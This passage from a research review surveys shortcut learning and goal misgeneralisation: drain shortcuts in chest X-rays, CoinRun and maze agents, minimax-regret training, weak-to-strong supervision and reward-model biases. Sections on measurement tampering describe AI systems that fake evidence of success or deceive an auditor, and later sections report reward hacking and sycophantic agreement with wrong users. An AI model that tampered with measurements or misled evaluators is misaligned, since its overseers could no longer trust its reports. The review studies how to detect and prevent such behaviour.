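Those methods have counterexamples to learn from here, because the correlation between drains and pneumothorax is far from complete. If the training set resembles the test set, about a fifth of its pneumothorax cases have no drain, and a model that detected only drains would miss them all. The problem is more like the ink marks around skin lesions than the quadrant problem. A drain reflects a doctor's diagnosis, so the most accurate predictor on these data probably uses both the drain and the lung, which makes this a structural failure. That may also explain DivDis's small gain,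 since a head that ignored the drain would fit the source labels less well.

### What a hospital could collect

For tumour slides, a hospital can start with measures that need no new labels, such as normalising the stain and using a model pretrained on pathology images. It would then need some labelled patches of its own to choose between models, because WILDS found that another hospital's labels do not reliably show which model will work. A few patches can be enough if the models differ greatly. By Lee and colleagues' bound for random labels, 44 give at least a 95% chance of telling a model with 95% accuracy from one with 50%. The bound assumes independent examples, so the patches should come from many slides.

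For chest X-rays, the most useful addition is a record of which images show a drain, but existing annotations are incomplete. According to *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), the NEATX annotations for CXR14 cover only images with a pneumothorax, so researchers train a detector to label the rest. The detector in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) took 30 minutes to train on a single graphics card, found every drain in its test set and was right on 97.1% of the images. The quality of such detectors varies, though. The one in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images from CheXpert, and the researchers kept only its most confident predictions.

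A hospital's own records could supply better counterexamples. X-rays taken before a drain went in show a collapsed lung without a drain, and those taken after the lung has re-expanded, but before the drain comes out, show a drain without a collapse. The first kind also matches the cases the model will be used on, some of which are subtle. Drain labels can stop a model from relying on the tube, but learning to detect a small, untreated collapse requires more X-rays of untreated patients with a confirmed diagnosis.

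## Agents and language models whose training fits two goals

An agent that always finds its reward in the same place may learn to go there even when the reward is absent. Group DRO can correct this only if some training cases separate the place from the reward. Where such cases are scarce, researchers working on agents have generated them in a simulator. In language models, methods that keep several explanations of the training data can detect some false reports of success, although a purpose-built detector does better. There appears to be no published test of group DRO or invariant risk minimisation (IRM) on reward models or post-training data that fit two goals equally well.

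### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, training adjusts an agent's policy, the rule that picks its actions, to earn more reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" were perfectly correlated and earned the same reward.

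Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random reachable places. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its abilities but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that got stuck or died would have failed differently, and probably less dangerously, because it would have been less able to act on its mistake.

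An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. To estimate how often, Langosco and colleagues measured how many coins an agent would touch if it could not see them. Their agents missed the coin slightly less often than such an agent would. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, and suggests that this small difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

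Agents went for the coin much more reliably when Langosco and colleagues added a few counterexamples by placing it at random in 2% of training levels, and more random levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in it.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where it was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner was by then an imperfect guide to the reward.

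In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that was placed at random. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The training reward was correct throughout, but it would have been the same whether the designer cared about the colour or the shape.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied what happens when levels that separate the two goals are rare but present (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 2025). They call a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal does badly on the true goal there. In a maze where the cheese is usually in the corner, a level with the cheese elsewhere is usually distinguishing.

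Ordinary training maximises the average return, which is the total reward with later rewards discounted. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and a share α of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always heads for the corner loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. For example, if one level in a thousand is distinguishing, ignoring the cheese lowers the average return by at most 0.001. Training that only gets within ε of the best average may therefore produce this agent if α is no larger than ε. For agents, the near-optimal set consists of the policies within ε of the best average.

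The alternative uses regret, the difference between the best return that any policy could earn on a level and the return that the agent earns:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here π is the agent's policy, θ is a level and V is the expected return. Minimax regret training looks for

min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

where Λ is any distribution over the possible levels. An adversary chooses the levels on which the agent has the most regret, and the agent trains on them. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can raise its regret by choosing levels with the cheese far from the corner.

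Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that minimising worst-case regret rules out goal misgeneralisation. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy plays every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on any mixture of levels it could meet in use. A slightly weaker guarantee holds when the agent sees only part of the level.

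They tested this in three grid worlds: a maze with cheese in the corner, a maze with cheese on a dish, and one where the agent collects keys to open chests. They varied the share of levels that distinguish the two goals from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Agents given ordinary training pursued the wrong goal until that share reached about 10% in the corner and chest tasks and about 1% in the dish task. The share needed therefore varies by task, and the 2% that was enough in CoinRun may not be enough elsewhere.

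Two training methods approximated the adversary. Prioritised level replay stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also edits stored levels to make similar ones. On the corner task, both methods led agents to the cheese when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. When a graph algorithm calculated the best possible return exactly, ACCEL worked in all three tasks at every share of distinguishing levels above zero.

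Developers can't usually calculate that best return, so the standard methods estimate it from the highest return the agent has earned on the level. With these estimates, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. The training levels mostly had three keys and ten chests, while the distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests, so an agent that had learned to hoard keys rarely opened many chests there by chance. Suppose it has never opened more than one of the three and now averages a return of 0.8. Ignoring the discount for later rewards, its estimated regret is 0.2 but its true regret is 2.2, so the adversary overlooks the levels that matter most.

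### Does minimax regret need counterexamples too?

Group DRO and minimax regret both train against the worst mixture. Minimax regret resembles group DRO with every possible level as its own group, and it does not require anyone to identify the shortcut in advance.

Regret is also measured against the best return achievable in each maze. If walls surround the cheese in one maze, every policy earns zero there, so maximising the lowest return would rate all policies the same. Regret in that maze is zero because no policy could do better, so the adversary chooses other mazes. Słowik and Bottou proposed much the same correction for group DRO.

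The largest practical difference is that an adversary with a simulator can build levels that the original training set lacked. When that set contained no distinguishing levels, prioritised level replay failed because it had none to store, and ACCEL failed when its edits could not create them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralisation, even when it started with no distinguishing levels, if its edits could move the cheese away from the corner.

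So the counterexamples need not exist at the start, but someone must be able to make them, and the reward must be correct in them. The mazes meet both conditions because the game awards points for cheese wherever it is. The bird pictures would meet them if software could paste a waterbird onto land and keep its label, and such pictures could also fill the empty groups in group DRO. The simulator therefore resolves the ambiguity, and the regret objective uses it efficiently by finding the informative levels even though nobody specifies them in advance.

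Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that this approach should improve with AI capabilities, since a more capable adversary would find rare, revealing situations more easily. They acknowledge that the designer's reward may be wrong in those same situations. The adversary would then concentrate training on the reward's mistakes.

### Good outcomes and good measurements

People often judge an AI system's work by measurements, such as whether a program passes its tests. A system could get good results by tampering with the measurements instead of doing the work. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing whether a language model can be made to recognise such tampering.

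In the simplest dataset, each example is a short Python program in which a vault holds a diamond, a robber tries to take it and a protector responds. Three measurements check the vault's hardness, its shine and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond". On the trusted examples, all three are correct. On the untrusted ones, a hard rock and altered code can make every measurement positive when the diamond is gone. Roger and colleagues call such a case a fake positive.

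"The diamond is there" and "the measurements indicate that it is there" therefore fit the trusted data equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that perfectly correct labels don't remove this kind of ambiguity. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, an agent that reports the truth and an agent that predicts what the evaluator would conclude are both optimal in training.

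Group DRO's reweighting would not help in the vault example, because the trusted set has no fake positives to upweight. The untrusted set has them, but the measurements label them as successes, so giving them extra weight would strengthen the wrong rule.

Daniels and colleagues applied ACE and DivDis to this problem, with the trusted examples as the labelled source and the untrusted ones as the unlabelled target. They scored each method by its AUC for ranking real positives above fake ones. They tested the methods on the vault programs and on stories written by GPT-4, in which an AI has to reach a profit target and may deceive the auditor. The three measurements in the stories are checking the bank's website, calling the bank and analysing the transactions.

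They compared both methods with two simple baselines and a specialised method from Roger and colleagues. One baseline is a classifier trained only on trusted examples, and the other predicts whether all the measurements will be positive. The specialised method looks for untrusted examples whose measurements contradict one another, which suggests failed tampering. It then trains a probe, a simple classifier on the language model's internal representations, to tell these examples from trusted ones. The probe can then flag successful tampering if the model's representations of it resemble those of failed tampering.

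Daniels and colleagues found that the specialised probe scored highest on both datasets, with 0.985 on the vaults and 0.961 on the stories. ACE scored within 0.01 of the probe on the vaults and well above the baselines on the stories. DivDis also beat the baselines but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories. Roger and colleagues had measured lower scores for the probe, 0.95 and 0.86, so comparisons between the two papers are unreliable.

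The mix rate may explain part of ACE's lead over DivDis. In the untrusted vault data, the diamond is present in about 40% of examples and all the measurements are positive in about 50%, so the two rules disagree on 10%. Independent predictions with those proportions would disagree on half. DivDis penalises the correct pair of rules because they aren't independent, while ACE's bound of 0.1 matches the rate at which they disagree.

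ACE also used a property of the task that the bird pictures lack. When the diamond is present, the measurements are almost always positive, so the two rules can disagree in only one direction. Daniels and colleagues trained the heads to disagree only in that direction. This determined in advance which head would track the diamond, so no one had to label untrusted examples to choose between them.

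ACE and DivDis used none of the measurements on the untrusted data, whereas the probe needs them. Daniels and colleagues therefore suggest that methods like ACE could be useful against a system careful enough never to leave evidence of failed tampering, but they did not test that case. Two of the four original datasets lack strong evidence of failed tampering. On one of these, where the task is to judge whether a program is correct, Roger and colleagues found that simple baselines did better than their probing methods, and no method performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on the true answers.

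### Learning from a weaker teacher

If people eventually supervise systems more capable than themselves, their labels will contain mistakes that those systems could recognise. Researchers study this situation with weak-to-strong training, in which a strong pretrained model (the student) learns from the labels of a weaker model (the teacher). The student often becomes more accurate than its teacher.

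Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, asked whether this still happens when some groups are rare. Let l be the share of minority examples in the teacher's labelled data, u their share in the unlabelled data that the teacher labels for the student, and t their share in the test. Suppose the student has plenty of unlabelled data and represents the groups quite differently from the teacher. Up to a common factor, their theory then gives these errors:

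teacher: k + M(t − l)²

student: 1 + M(u − l)²

The number k is at least 2 and grows with the complexity of the teacher's representation of the groups, while M measures how differently the teacher represents the groups. The table uses k = 2, M = 20 and a test set with groups of equal size.

| Minority share, teacher's data | Minority share, student's data | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
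| 40% | 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 10% | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 10% | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 50% | 5.2 | 4.2 |

In the second row, the student is worse than its teacher, and no amount of unlabelled data would help. More surprisingly, the last row shows that balancing the student's data makes the student worse. This happens because the student learns the average of the teacher's errors over the unlabelled data, and that average is smallest when the data have the same mix of groups as the teacher's training data.

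Experiments with pretrained image models showed the same pattern on Waterbirds and three other datasets. More minority examples in the unlabelled data increased the student's gain over its teacher if the teacher had learned from balanced data, but reduced it if the teacher had learned from skewed data. This differs from the usual advice to balance the groups, which assumes correct labels.

Liu and colleagues propose training the student again on the examples it is most confident about. They also replace the usual loss with (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's label and q is between 0 and 1. If p is 0.01, the usual loss is 4.6, but the new loss with q = 0.7 is 1.4, so training pushes a confident student less strongly to copy what may be a teacher's mistake. The second round of training improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by an average of 21%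 relative to ordinary weak-to-strong training, and by 4% and 8% on two other datasets.

This theory does not cover a choice between two goals. In its equations, the label depends only on the intended feature, and the group affects how accurately a model can estimate the relation between the two. No shortcut predicts the labels by itself. If a teacher always followed a shortcut, its labels would give the student no evidence for any other rule, and a student that matched them perfectly would follow the shortcut too. The experiments also trained only a final layer on fixed image features, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to language models.

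### Pictures that mislead vision-language models

Large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are trained on such large and varied data that nobody can list the shortcuts in it. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* instead started from 11,225 questions in existing benchmarks that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, then used GPT-4o and human reviewers to find 194 errors that a misleading feature could explain. One picture shows a person with an umbrella in sunshine, which might lead a model to answer that it is raining.

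For each case they generated ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more.

None of the 15 models tested scored above 37.9% on the 124 original pictures, although random guessing would score 40.7%. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, the models scored between 64% and 85%. Part of this gap comes from selecting pictures that GPT-4o had already got wrong. Newer models have since replaced most of the 15. A prompt that warned about misleading features raised GPT-4o's score from 16.1% to 41.9%, while asking it to reason step by step raised the score only to 25.0%.

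Fine-tuning worked better. The table gives percentage accuracy on original pictures with types of misleading features that were absent from fine-tuning, and on ordinary pictures.

| Fine-tuned on | Llama 3.2, misleading | Llama 3.2, ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL, misleading | Qwen2.5-VL, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Original misleading pictures | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
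| Generated misleading pictures | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Generated misleading and ordinary pictures | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

Generated pictures roughly doubled accuracy on the unseen kinds but lowered it by 14 to 17 points on ordinary pictures. The researchers conclude that the models had learned to use the whole scene, and that models normally get some of their accuracy from shortcuts.

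The fine-tuning data also fit a simpler rule, which is to avoid the answer that seems most obvious, because every generated picture has a prominent feature that suggests a wrong answer. A model that learned this rule would do well on new kinds of misleading picture but fail on ordinary ones, where the obvious answer is usually right. Ordinary pictures are counterexamples to the rule, which may be why the mixed set recovered about half of the lost accuracy. The paper does not distinguish between the two explanations.

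### Preferences, agreement and position

Developers often finish training a language model with a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of answers and then scores new ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that a reward model may learn to treat an answer's length as a sign of quality. It can then predict held-out comparisons accurately and still fail systematically on some prompts or for a minority of raters.

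*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the problem with a formula. The learned reward r for an answer combines its true acceptability q with a spurious feature s:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

If q and s are equal for every answer in the preference data, r equals q whatever α is, so one cannot tell from those data how much the reward model relies on the spurious feature. The value of α matters once q and s differ. Suppose α is 0.6, one answer has q = 0.8 and s = 0.2, and another has q = 0.5 and s = 0.9. Their rewards are 0.56 and 0.66, so training favours the worse answer. In the paper's own example, optimising a reward that had looked predictive lowers the true acceptance rate.

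One remedy is to ask people about the features whose role the data don't determine. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes this for robots whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. The robot finds the features whose weights are still uncertain after its lessons, then chooses comparisons that would determine those weights. This method resembles active querying in DivDis, but it requires a list of candidate features.

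Training can also fit two goals when every training answer is correct. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports that language models trained on multiple-choice questions whose right answer was always option A learned to favour that position. Further training without the bias reversed this preference, but unevenly. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) suggests how such changes could happen quickly. If a model already contains several policies for different conditions, reinforcement learning may change which one it expresses without altering the policies.

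Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on arithmetic problems in which the user proposes an answer and the model confirms it. The user was always right, so the training data fit both checking the answer and agreeing with the user. They then tested the models with users who proposed wrong answers, for example that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, and counted how often the models agreed.

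They then applied consistency training, which is related to domain-invariant training. One version trains a model to have the same internal activations for a plain prompt and for the same prompt with a misleading cue. This increased wrongful agreement by an average of 18.8 percentage points and reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs. The models often gave agreeable answers even to the plain prompts, so matching those prompts reinforced the fault. As with domain-adversarial training, matching the activations did not ensure correct answers.

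The same version reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is graded, by an average of 55.2 points. It had no reliable effect on restaurant reviews where a mention of ambience predicted one rating in training and the opposite rating in the test. Most of the harm from agreement appeared in models without instruction tuning. In one comparison across consistency methods, wrongful agreement rose by 19.8 points in base models and hardly changed in instruction-tuned ones.

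None of these papers trains a reward model or a language model's policy with group DRO or IRM on data that fit two goals equally well. DoReMi used group DRO on language models only to set the mix of training text. The closest test of invariance is *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, using training environments designed to differ in how strongly the shortcut predicts the label. IRM would have no such variation to use if, in every environment, all raters preferred the longer answer and the longer answer was always better.
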